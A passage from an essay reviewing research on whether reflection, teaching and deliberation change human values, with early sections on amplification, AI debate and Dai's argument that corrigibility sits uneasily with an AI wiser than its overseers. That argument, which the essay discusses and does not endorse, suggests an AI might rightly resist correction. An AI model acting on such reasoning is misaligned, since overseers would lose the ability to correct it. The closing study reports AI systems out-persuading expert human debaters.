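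Even a successful result would have shown little about values, because both tasks had correct answers. Ought, a research organisation, ran a closer imitation of HCH in which people evaluated claims about film reviews, each seeing only one step of an argument. This tested whether a group could divide up a judgment, but participants didn't have to make moral choices, such as whether to be kinder.

Experiments on debate have produced clearer results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about stories they couldn't read. The judges answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly after following a debate between AI systems that had read the story, compared with 60 per cent without help.

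In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues studied topics closer to people's commitments. Their judges, who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change, assessed factual claims more accurately after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser. This suggests that debate can sometimes overcome strong opinions. But the researchers scored the judges on factual accuracy, so a judge could do well without caring any more than before about people who catch COVID-19.

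A test of values would be harder to score. Researchers can check an answer about a lighthouse keeper story against the text, but they have no agreed answers for scoring Frank's thinking about Dan.

In late 2025, Dai returned to this difficulty with a rule from cryptography, where experts warn people not to rely on a code they invented themselves until others have reviewed it thoroughly. He urged AI researchers to be as cautious with their own answers to basic questions about ethics. Amplifying one person's judgment would break this rule if nobody outside the system could review the result.

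*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, which Dai posted that December, raises a problem for anyone who hopes a wiser AI will supply the review. Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and leave people in control. Dai thinks humans are rather bad at strategy and philosophy, so a corrigible AI would often have to accept correction from people who were wrong about very important matters. He finds it hard to see how to justify that to an AI that understood those matters better.

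In a related discussion, one researcher doubted that anyone needs extreme philosophical competence. The researcher thought people need only build an AI that faithfully pursues their interests on long, open-ended tasks they can't check, and then hand the work over to it. Another participant replied that building such an AI might itself require that competence.

Suppose such an AI concludes, correctly, that Frank should care about Dan. Frank tells it that it has made a mistake and that he wants the house with the pool. If it is corrigible, it stops arguing and buys him the house.

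## Experiments on thinking longer and on teaching ethics

Researchers have given people ten extra seconds to think, a clearer explanation of a game or a class on ethics, and checked whether they became more generous. These are weak forms of amplification compared with giving Frank a billion copies of himself, and most of the results concern what people do or say. Changes in values are harder to detect, because people can also become more or less generous after correcting a mistake.

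### Ten seconds to decide

In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued that people's first impulse is often to cooperate and that thinking makes them more selfish. Their explanation was that helping is a habit from daily life that careful thought can override, which is also how Rand later explained the results at Harvard.

In one experiment, 211 students played in groups of four. Each student had $4 and could put any of it into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally, so each player got back half of his own contribution. If everyone gave everything, each ended with $8, but a player who kept his $4 while the others gave theirs ended with $10. Some students had to decide within ten seconds, and the others had to wait at least ten seconds. Among those who followed their timing rule, the hurried students gave about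 15 percentage points more of their money than those who had to wait.

But many of the hurried students had missed the deadline, and Rand and his co-authors excluded them. This can make time pressure seem to increase giving even when it has no effect. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 70 per cent of their money, and half decide slowly and give 40 per cent, with or without a time limit. Only the quick half meets the deadline, so the hurried group averages 70 per cent. Almost everyone in the other group can wait the required ten seconds, so that group averages 55 per cent. The 15-point difference comes entirely from excluding the slow people who missed the deadline.

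Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people aged 18 to 34. Rand helped plan the replication. About two-thirds of the participants given a deadline missed it.

| Extra share of their money that hurried people gave, in percentage points | Everyone counted | Only those who kept to the time limit |
|---|---|---|
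| Original experiment | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Replication | −0.4 | 10.4 |

When everyone was counted, the replication's margin of error ran from −2.6 to 1.9 points, so telling people to hurry made little or no difference. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that the larger gap in the right-hand column probably came from leaving people out. Because so many people missed the deadline, the replication's main result could understate the effect of actually hurrying. But the instructions did change how long people took. In the Hungarian laboratory, for example, the hurried group averaged 14 seconds and the other group 27.

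Before the replication, Rand had combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*. Some of the studies limited thought in other ways, such as making people remember a string of digits while they chose. He found that intuition went with more cooperation in games where selfishness always pays better. With the replication and other new experiments added, there are 82 experiments on one-off games, and the estimated effect of encouraging intuition falls to about 2 percentage points. Most of that comes from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. Without them, the effect is about 1 point, which could easily be chance. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (2020), a similar analysis of giving to people who can't give anything back, also found no overall effect of intuition.

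Telling people to follow their feelings does seem to make them act more prosocially. PsyPost's *Asking people to use your heart rather than your brain increases prosocial* (2022) describes an experiment by Manja Gärtner and colleagues in which 1,828 people from across the Swedish population played several games for real money. But Capraro warns in *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) that such instructions may lead people to do what they think an emotional or a reasonable person is supposed to do. Even if the participants weren't trying to please the experimenters, being told to use their hearts may have made them act on an affection they already had, which Hume would have called a calm passion.

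Capraro also points out that people under time pressure can usually spend as long as they like on the instructions, so they may have finished thinking before the clock starts. In the version of his review published in 2024, he combined results on cooperation, giving, honesty and several other kinds of choice. He concluded that intuition mainly favours rules of thumb that protect the person who follows them, such as avoiding harm and refusing to accept less than others get, which would make intuition neither simply kind nor simply selfish.

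### First choices and second thoughts

*Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* (Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, 2021) tested whether people change their minds when they have time to think, which comparing hurried people with unhurried ones can't show. Participants made each choice twice. The first time, they memorised a pattern of dots and then had between two and six seconds to choose. Remembering the dots used up the attention they would have needed to think. The second time, they had no dots to remember and no time limit, but in the last four of the seven studies they had to spend at least ten seconds on the choice.

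The researchers recruited 796 people, either Hungarian students or English speakers taking part online. In the dictator game, they chose between a nearly equal split of 100 points and one that favoured them. In the public-goods game, they decided whether to contribute to a pool shared with one other player. In the ultimatum game, they could accept an unfair offer or reject it, in which case neither player got anything. Bago and colleagues counted rejection as prosocial because the player gives up their own share to punish selfishness, though some people may reject out of spite.

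In the first study, people made the selfish choice both times in 43 per cent of rounds and the generous choice both times in 40 per cent. They switched from generous to selfish in 8 per cent of rounds and from selfish to generous in 9 per cent, so the extra time left overall generosity almost unchanged.

| Game and participants | Final selfish choices that replaced a prosocial first choice | Final prosocial choices that replaced a selfish first choice |
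|---|---|---|
| Dictator, Hungary | 15% | 20% |
| Dictator, Hungary, forced to wait | 12% | 20% |
| Dictator, online, forced to wait | 8% | 28% |
| Ultimatum, Hungary | 21% | 9% |
| Ultimatum, online, forced to wait | 6% | 23% |
| Public goods, Hungary | 16% | 18% |
| Public goods, online, forced to wait | 25% | 25% |

In every study, most people whose final choice was generous had made that choice straight away, and so had most people whose final choice was selfish. If people needed to think in order to make either choice, most of those who ended up with it would have started with the other.

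In rounds where one option was both fair and better for the participant, people picked it between 77 and 97 per cent of the time, so their first choices weren't guesses. Separate groups who answered only once, with no time limit, made similar choices, which suggests that participants didn't stick with their first answers just to look consistent.

Thinking slightly reduced cooperation in the public-goods games, as Rand would predict. In the Hungarian study, 10.6 per cent of choices changed from generous to selfish and 6.1 per cent changed the other way, so cooperation fell by 4.5 percentage points.

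People may think longest when they are torn. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, which combines studies with 5,232 participants, sorts people by how much weight they normally give to other people's payoffs. Slower choices were more cooperative among self-interested people and less cooperative among prosocial people. This doesn't show that the extra time changed anyone's choice. A selfish person tempted to share, or a generous person tempted to keep the money, may take longer because of the temptation.

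These results count against the idea that a pause makes people kinder, but we can learn little from them about long reflection. Participants saw the same few numbers twice and received no arguments or information about the other player. Similarly, Frank wouldn't learn about Dan's two-hour bus journey by thinking about Dan's request for ten more seconds. Bago and colleagues accept that information about the other person could change people's choices.

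### Generosity by mistake

More than a third of the people in the 21-laboratory replication failed questions about the game's payoffs. Excluding them didn't reveal any effect of time pressure. But their wrong answers raise a different problem, because someone who thinks he will get back more than he gives isn't being generous.

In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995), the economist James Andreoni tried to separate kindness from confusion as reasons for giving. He had 120 students play ten rounds in groups of five. Each unit a player gave returned half a unit to every member of the group, including the giver. One set of students kept what they earned. A second set won prizes according to how their earnings ranked. The total prize money was fixed, so giving couldn't make the group richer, and it lowered the giver's rank. Anyone who gave under those rules had probably misunderstood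 them. A third set saw their ranks but still kept what they earned.

The first set of students gave about 44 per cent of their money on average, the second about 13 per cent and the third about 23 per cent. Andreoni attributed the 13 per cent to confusion. The extra 10 points in the third set looked like kindness, since those students saw their ranks, as the second set did, but could make the others better off. The remaining 21 points in the first set could have been confusion or kindness, because seeing the ranks may have helped players realise that giving cost them money, or may have made them more competitive. He estimated that about three-quarters of the students cooperated in a typical round, and that about half of these were confused and half were kind.

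Suppose 100 people play a game and 75 give, 38 of them only because they misunderstand the rules. If a tutor then explains the rules perfectly without changing anyone's values, the number of givers falls to 37. The 38 who stopped never wanted to give, but someone who only counted the gifts would conclude that the teaching had made people selfish.

Better reasoning can also increase generosity, as it did for the caring player who gave more once she understood the rules. But if more people give by mistake than hold back by mistake, it will reduce generosity overall.

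Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West argued in *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games* (2013) that confusion explains even more of the giving. Some of their 236 participants played the usual game. Others put money into a "black box" that paid them according to a formula, and didn't know that anyone else was affected. The black-box group put in about as much as people in the usual game. A third group got extra information about how their contributions benefited the other players and gave less.

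The black-box result is less decisive than it looks, because the two groups could have contributed similar amounts for different reasons. People who don't know what the box does have a good reason to put some money in and see what happens, but people who have read the rules of a public-goods game don't. The third group's behavior is harder to explain if people contribute out of kindness, since those who cared about the others should have welcomed the news that they were helping.

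In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had 72 people play a public-goods game with computers and told them their partners were computers. Many still matched the computers' contributions, as people in other experiments match those of human partners. Nobody owes fairness to a computer, yet economists had usually taken such matching as a sign of fairness. The participants with the worst understanding of the game contributed the most.

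A later experiment partly restored the case for kindness. Guangrong Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained people more thoroughly before they played and checked that they knew which choice would earn them most. They gave more to humans than to computers, though some gave to the computers too, perhaps because contributing felt like the proper thing to do. How much more people give to humans than to computers is a better measure of concern for others than the total they give, because misunderstanding the rules should affect both amounts.

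These experiments record behaviour, but their comparisons come closer than most to measuring values. They also offer a simple explanation for any finding that thinking makes people selfish. If extra time helps a confused player work out that giving loses him money, he will give less without any change in his values.

### Do ethics professors behave better?

If reflection improves people, years of it should make a visible difference. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and Joshua Rust tested this on ethics professors, who reflect on morality for a living. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), they surveyed nearly 600 American professors about matters such as voting, giving to charity, phoning their mothers and eating meat. About a third were ethicists, a third were other philosophers and the rest were from other departments.

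| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Professors in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Said they ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

The ethicists were three times as likely as professors in other fields to condemn eating meat, but they ate it nearly as often. The differences in the second row were small enough to be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Rust also checked some behaviour directly by looking up voting records and sending professors emails that appeared to come from students. The ethicists voted and replied at about the same rates as the other professors.

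Schwitzgebel's earlier paper, *Do ethicists steal more books?* (2009), found that obscure recent ethics books were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing from leading academic libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy. Mostly professors and advanced students borrow such books, but nobody knows who took the missing ones, so the result is an uncertain measure of ethicists' conduct.

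Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries for *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2019). They too found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors on most questions. The exception was eating meat, which ethicists condemned more strongly and reported doing less. Moral beliefs and behavior can therefore be correlated, at least when people report their own behavior.

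None of these comparisons shows how studying ethics affects a person. Perhaps people who find morality difficult are drawn to the subject and would have behaved worse without it. Professors in every field are also educated and have comfortable jobs, and they may already have done most of the thinking that affects everyday conduct. Most of the figures also come from the professors' own reports.

Training in philosophy seems to improve reasoning. Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, used data on more than 600,000 American students. Philosophy majors did better than other students on tests of verbal and logical reasoning, and reported better intellectual habits, even after the researchers adjusted for differences that existed when they entered college. The study didn't measure moral conduct, but its results make it less likely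 that ethicists behave no better than other people simply because philosophy teaches them nothing.

Schwitzgebel suggests another explanation in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (2019). He thinks most people want to be about as morally good as the people around them. An ethicist who concludes that eating meat is wrong, but sees colleagues ordering steak, can change his opinion about what morality requires and still aim to be average. If so, his reasoning has corrected a belief but hasn't changed the value that determines what he eats, which is his wish not to be morally worse than his peers.

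### A class about meat

Teachers can avoid the problem of who chooses to study ethics by assigning topics at random. For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article on the assigned topic, could watch a related video, and then spent 50 minutes in a discussion group.

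In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. To measure behaviour as well as belief, the researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students before and after the class.

| Purchases of at least $4.99 that included meat | Before the class | After the class |
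|---|---|---|
| Students who studied meat | 52% | 45% |
| Students who studied charity | 52% | 52% |

A fall of 7 percentage points is large for one reading and less than an hour of discussion, and it was measured from receipts, so it didn't depend on the students' memories. But the receipts covered only students whose food purchases on campus could be traced, and those students might have eaten more meat elsewhere. A second test, in which the researchers handed out food vouchers, showed no effect, but few students used them.

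In the follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), the same three researchers tested which part of the class had worked. All 730 students read an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels and discussed it in small groups. Half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the film made no difference. Thirty-nine per cent of students pledged to avoid such meat for a day, and the film did not clearly affect that share either.

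The researchers had receipts for 113 of these students. Meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of their larger purchases, but its share stayed the same among 226 students who hadn't taken the class. The drop may have been bigger among those who saw the film, but there were too few students to tell. The comparison with students outside the class is also weaker than in the first study, because nobody assigned students to the class at random.

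So the reading and discussion were enough to change students' opinions without the film. But every student got both, so the follow-up can't separate the effect of Rachels's argument from the effect of being among classmates who took it seriously. If Schwitzgebel is right that people aim to be average, the discussion may have changed students' opinions by changing what they thought was average.

Experiments on charitable giving have tried to isolate the effect of argument. In *Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022), Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May had people online read either philosophical arguments for donating, a story about a child whom donations had helped, or an unrelated text. Most of the experiments then offered participants a chance of winning $10 and asked how much of it they would give away. People who read the story gave about $1 more than those who read the unrelated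 text, but the arguments alone had no clear effect.

Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, also ran a contest to find an argument that would increase charitable donations. The winner, by Singer and Matthew Lindauer, raised the average donation from about $2.60 to about $4, which shows that a short written argument can change what people do with money. But the winning text described children going blind from a disease that is cheap to prevent, so it also gave readers a vivid picture and a fact that many of them probably didn't know.

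Other experiments on meat suggest that such effects can last but are usually small. In *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (2023), Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante randomly assigned students to a 50-minute talk about meat and global warming or to an unrelated talk. Students who heard the talk about meat were 5.6 percentage points less likely to choose it, and showed no sign of returning to their old habits over three years. But the talk also covered the health benefits of eating less meat, so even students who cared only about themselves had a reason to change their diet.

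Seth Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur combined trials with about 87,000 participants in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (2025). The interventions ranged from persuasion to rearranging menus. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, which means a typical treated person would eat less meat than about 53% of untreated people. A philosophy class may have a larger effect, but results from one university may not hold elsewhere.

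It is also unclear whether the classes changed anyone's values. Rachels's argument starts from the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, which most students already accept. A student who cares about animals and learns how farms treat pigs can stop buying bacon without caring about anything new. He had been making a decision error, because buying bacon was worse by his own values than he realised. Another student may have known about the farms and not cared until the discussion. Both students' receipts would show the same change, so they can't be used to tell whether a student's values changed.

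### Does economics make students selfish?

Economics courses offer a way to test whether training in reasoning can make people's values worse. They teach people to reason about their choices, often with models in which everyone pursues their own interests. If this training makes students selfish, better reasoning about one's own interests may weaken concern for others.

Early comparisons suggested that studying economics makes people less cooperative. Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported in *Economists free ride, does anyone else?* (1981) that new graduate students in economics put about 20 per cent of their money into a common pool, compared with about 49 per cent for other participants. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert H. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had students play a one-off prisoner's dilemma for money. Economics majors defected about 60 per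 cent of the time, compared with about 39 per cent for other students.

But selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. Marwell and Ames's students had only just started graduate school, though most had presumably studied some economics already. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier examined actual donations in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (2003). Every term, students at the University of Zurich decided whether to contribute to two funds for students in need. Business students gave less often than others even before their first lecture, and further study didn't widen the gap.

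Daniele Girardi and colleagues (2021) separated the two explanations in *Does economics make you selfish?* They tested students before and after intermediate microeconomics courses at an American university, and did the same with students who weren't taking one. The effect of the course is then:

(economics students after − economics students before) − (other students after − other students before)

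Suppose economics students give 30 per cent of their money in September and 28 per cent in December, while other students go from 40 to 38 per cent. Both groups fell by 2 points, so the course had no effect. The 10-point gap in December came from who had enrolled, but someone who saw only the December figures might blame the course.

Girardi and colleagues measured students' generosity in games with real money and asked them how selfish they thought other people were. They found no discernible effect on either over one term in any of four intermediate courses, which differed considerably in content. The second result is relevant to the man at the warehouse who expects nothing from his colleagues. If economics had taught students to expect selfishness, they might have started to withhold help and then received less of it, even though their own values hadn't changed at first. However, intermediate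 students have usually taken an introductory course already, so the study could have missed an earlier effect.

John Ifcher and Homa Zarghamee did find a short-term effect. In *The rapid evolution of homo economicus* (2018), they randomly assigned people to a brief lesson that included the assumption of self-interest, then had them play several games. After the lesson, people behaved more selfishly in the prisoner's dilemma, where it might have helped them see which choice paid best. But they also kept more money in the dictator game, where the choice that pays best is obvious without a lesson.

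So the lesson did more than correct a mistake about payoffs. It may have briefly changed what people cared about, or suggested to them that the experimenters considered selfishness the sensible way to play. Girardi and colleagues' results make a lasting change in values less likely, at least from an ordinary course.

### What would count as a change in values

The studies of confusion give the clearest evidence that better reasoning corrects decision errors. Once people understand a game, they act more in line with their own values, and many of them give less. There is no equally clear evidence that reasoning corrects the values themselves. Ten extra seconds to think hardly changed people's choices, and ethicists held stricter moral opinions but seldom behaved better. The best evidence that reasoning can correct values comes from the classes on eating meat, which changed both opinions and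 purchases. But those classes taught facts and moral arguments together, so their effects can't be separated.

A better experiment would separate the effect of learning about farms from the effect of discussing the ethics. All the students would first learn how farms treat animals and answer questions to test their understanding. Half would then discuss whether that treatment was wrong, while the rest spent the same amount of time discussing something else. Weeks later, the campus restaurant would vary the price of the meat dish. If the students who had discussed the ethics turned down bigger discounts on meat than the others did, the difference couldn't come from knowing more about farms. It could still come from wanting to look good in front of classmates, so the students would have to order alone, from a machine.

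## Experiments on deliberating with other people and with AI

The classes on meat combined reading with discussion. Other experiments mainly test conversation, either with fellow citizens or with an AI system. Researchers usually ask participants what they think of a policy before and after the conversation, but their answers may change for reasons that have nothing to do with values.

Suppose a town asks its voters whether to take in a refugee family. Grace and Neil both think the move would raise the family's welfare by 20 units and lower the neighbours' by 10, and both give a refugee's welfare 0.4 times the weight of a neighbour's. The weighted benefit is 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is less than 10, so both say no. After a discussion, Grace accepts that the neighbours would lose only 6 units and changes her answer to yes. Neil doesn't believe the new figure, but he has spent the day next to a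 woman who fled a war, and he now gives a refugee's welfare a weight of 0.6. That makes the benefit 12, so he says yes too. Both switch from no to yes on the questionnaire, although only Neil's values have changed.

A second question could tell them apart. If the town asked about another family whose arrival would be worth 20 and would definitely cost 10, Neil would say yes and Grace would say no. Researchers can also ask people directly, before and after a discussion, how important helping others or being wealthy is as a guiding principle in their lives. But during the discussion, people may come to understand a word like "fairness" differently or learn which answer makes a good impression.

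### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on the event, called America in One Room.

The organisers randomly assigned participants to groups of about 13, each with a moderator trained not to reveal their own views. A briefing, checked by experts with opposing opinions, set out the strongest arguments for and against 47 proposals. Each group also agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Nobody voted or tried to reach a joint decision. Participants privately rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before the event and at the end. A comparison group of 844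 voters answered essentially the same questions without taking part.

Republicans and Democrats began far apart on 26 of the proposals. By the end they had moved closer on 22 of these, and the change was statistically significant on 19. That count includes a trade agreement that both parties ended up supporting. The comparison group hardly changed.

| Average rating, before and after | Democrats | Republicans |
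|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

In all six examples, both parties moved in the same direction. The gap narrowed in the first five because one party moved further than the other, and it widened slightly in the last. So people seem to have responded to something that both sides heard, rather than just compromising.

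On the economic proposals, that was probably a belief about consequences. Democrats worried that the bonds would add to the national debt, and about setting one minimum wage for places with very different costs. These are reasons to think a policy will work badly, and someone can accept them without caring less about poor children.

Immigration is a better candidate for a change in values. Everyone in the sample was a registered voter, so it included no undocumented immigrants, but many participants talked about undocumented relatives or acquaintances. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, told Stanford News (2021) that people came to see one another as human beings and developed empathy. According to the same article, attitudes shifted as people learned how a policy would affect others personally. This explanation fits Grace as well as Neil, since a Republican who hears about a neighbour's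 deported cousin learns a fact and may also start to care.

Information alone probably wasn't enough. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier events of this kind at which people who received only the briefing changed their opinions little or not at all. But conversation carries information that a briefing leaves out, such as what it is like to be the cousin, so this doesn't settle which of the two changed people's opinions.

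Participants also rated their feelings towards the other party on a thermometer scale. Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose from about 19 to 33, and Republicans' ratings of Democrats from about 20 to 35. These ratings come closer to measuring concern for others than opinions about trade do. Still, a Democrat may have felt warmer because meeting Republicans corrected her mistaken belief that they were hostile.

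The changes in opinion don't seem to have lasted well. PolicyEd (2022), a teaching site, asks students why participants "ultimately went back to their old views", but adds that they were more likely to take part in civil society in the long run. Fishkin and colleagues say that some effects faded, but that participants' voting intentions still differed sharply from the comparison group's more than a year later. The weekend may not have changed anyone's values for long, or going home to the same friends and news sources may have changed them back.

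### Evenings with people who already agree

An earlier experiment in Colorado had nearly the opposite result. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups, usually of six people from the same city, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative.

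Because the two cities moved in opposite directions on each issue, a good discussion among sincere people must have moved at least one of them further from better values, whatever standard we use. This holds unless the cities' opinions had nothing to do with values.

Fishkin and colleagues discuss two explanations Sunstein has given for results like this. People in a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for their own side, and they compare themselves with the others and adjust their views to fit in.

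A made-up example shows how the first explanation works. Suppose there are ten arguments for a climate treaty and ten against it, and each supporter happens to know three of those for it and one of those against it. When six supporters pool what they know, they will have on average 8.8 different arguments for the treaty and 4.7 against it. Each of them used to know 2 more arguments for the treaty than against it, and now knows about 4 more. If they judge by that difference, they will become more confident, even though nobody has lied and everyone has learned more arguments against the treaty. If the group instead had three supporters and three opponents, with each opponent knowing three arguments against the treaty and one for it, they would end with an average of 7.5 arguments on each side.

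A careful reasoner would notice who was in the group and take that into account. Few people do this well, and amplification could make it harder, because a group made up only of copies of Frank would be more like-minded than any group in Boulder.

The Dallas event guarded against both of the causes Sunstein proposes. Random groups, balanced briefings and moderators who raised neglected arguments made it harder for one side's case to dominate. Private ratings, with no show of hands, reduced the pressure to conform. Fishkin and colleagues also think people reason more accurately when they expect to justify their views to others, as Singer would predict.

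Privacy alone doesn't seem to stop opinions from becoming more extreme. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie report that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike after the Colorado discussions. So the mixture of people and the balance of arguments probably mattered more. But the two experiments also differed in length, size and much else, and no comparison of the two has shown which feature mattered most.

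Discussion can still shift the views of a balanced group if one side is easier to argue for. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. The juries awarded systematically more money than their typical member had favoured beforehand. They concluded that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. A juror who wants a higher award can say that the company will hardly notice a small sum, while a juror who wants a lower one has less to say. Deliberation also made the awards more erratic. When jurors rated how severe the punishment should be instead of naming a sum, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

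A person thinking alone could drift in the same way if, like Frank, he finds it easier to give reasons for his dread of losing money than for his guilt.

### Asking which value is wiser

The Dallas and Colorado questionnaires recorded what people wanted done. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to record what people care about and which of those things people consider wiser. The researchers wanted a better guide for training AI systems than a short list of vague principles.

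The study recruited 500 Americans, chosen to represent the population by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three difficult messages that someone might send a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl says she is considering an abortion and asks what to do. GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI, then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant offered a slogan, GPT-4 asked what they had paid attention to when they faced a similar choice, or what someone they admired would pay attention to.

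The interview produced a "values card", a list of things the person attends to when choosing and sees as part of living well. Klingefjord and colleagues left out criteria that were only means to an end. For example, when someone chooses a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, being able to talk intimately there might count as a value, but the restaurant being open doesn't. The criteria on the card are therefore close to what a person cares about for its own sake.

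Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three of them and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues considered a new value wiser in a situation if a person who had learned to choose by it no longer needed the old one there. This could be because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or because it balances the old one against other concerns. Most participants agreed, for example, that helping someone work out what they think is wiser than handing them a list of different viewpoints.

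Whenever a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To rank the values, they used PageRank, the method Google developed for web pages. A value scores well if people judge it wiser than other values that have scored well. This can favour people with relevant experience. The value that came up most often in interviews with women who had considered an abortion was "informed autonomy". As more participants' judgments came in, it rose in the PageRank results but fell slightly in a simple vote count.

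People liked the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, including many whose value hadn't won. The arrows formed only one small circle, in which each value was judged wiser than the one before it. If people had answered at random, or if liberals and conservatives had completely different ideas of moral growth, there would probably have been more circles or far fewer majorities.

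This is some evidence that people who disagree about policy still recognise the same steps as progress. But the participants judged changes in fictional people, and nobody checked whether the participants' own choices changed. The three messages were also about how to advise someone else, so a participant could endorse a generous value without giving anything up. Frank might well agree that it's wise to listen patiently to a frightened girl and still refuse to lend his brother money.

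The stories are a more serious problem. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants who said yes may have recognised a wiser value or may just have been persuaded by a good story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants a story in which someone moves from the supposedly wiser value back to the other, for equally good reasons. If those participants also said that the person had become wiser, the arrow would be very weak evidence that one value is wiser than the other.

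Even if the arrows survived that test, agreement wouldn't show that the winning values were good. The definition of "wiser" refers only to what someone thinks they have learned about their own values. Caligula might discover that he enjoyed his victims' screams because they showed fear. He could then pursue fear without needing the screams, and consider himself wiser. A society of people like him could agree on such changes and produce a consistent graph. Klingefjord and colleagues deliberately avoid relying on any ultimate standard of morality, so their method, like reflective equilibrium, depends on people starting with mostly decent values.

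### AI as a mediator and as a persuader

An AI system can also help people deliberate by writing down what they might agree on. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), published in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues trained a system that read a group's opinions, drafted a joint statement, and revised it after the group criticised it. In experiments with 5,734 participants in total, people preferred the system's statements to ones written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. As in Dallas, though, people's views can move closer together without getting better.

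In more recent experiments, AI systems argued for an assigned side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading systems with human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 written conversations without being told whether their partner was human. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for a position on British policy that the researchers had chosen in advance. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

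| Who did the persuading | Average shift, in points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Among people who began opposed to the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

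The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much it wrote. It produced about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuaders who made more claims tended to shift opinions more.

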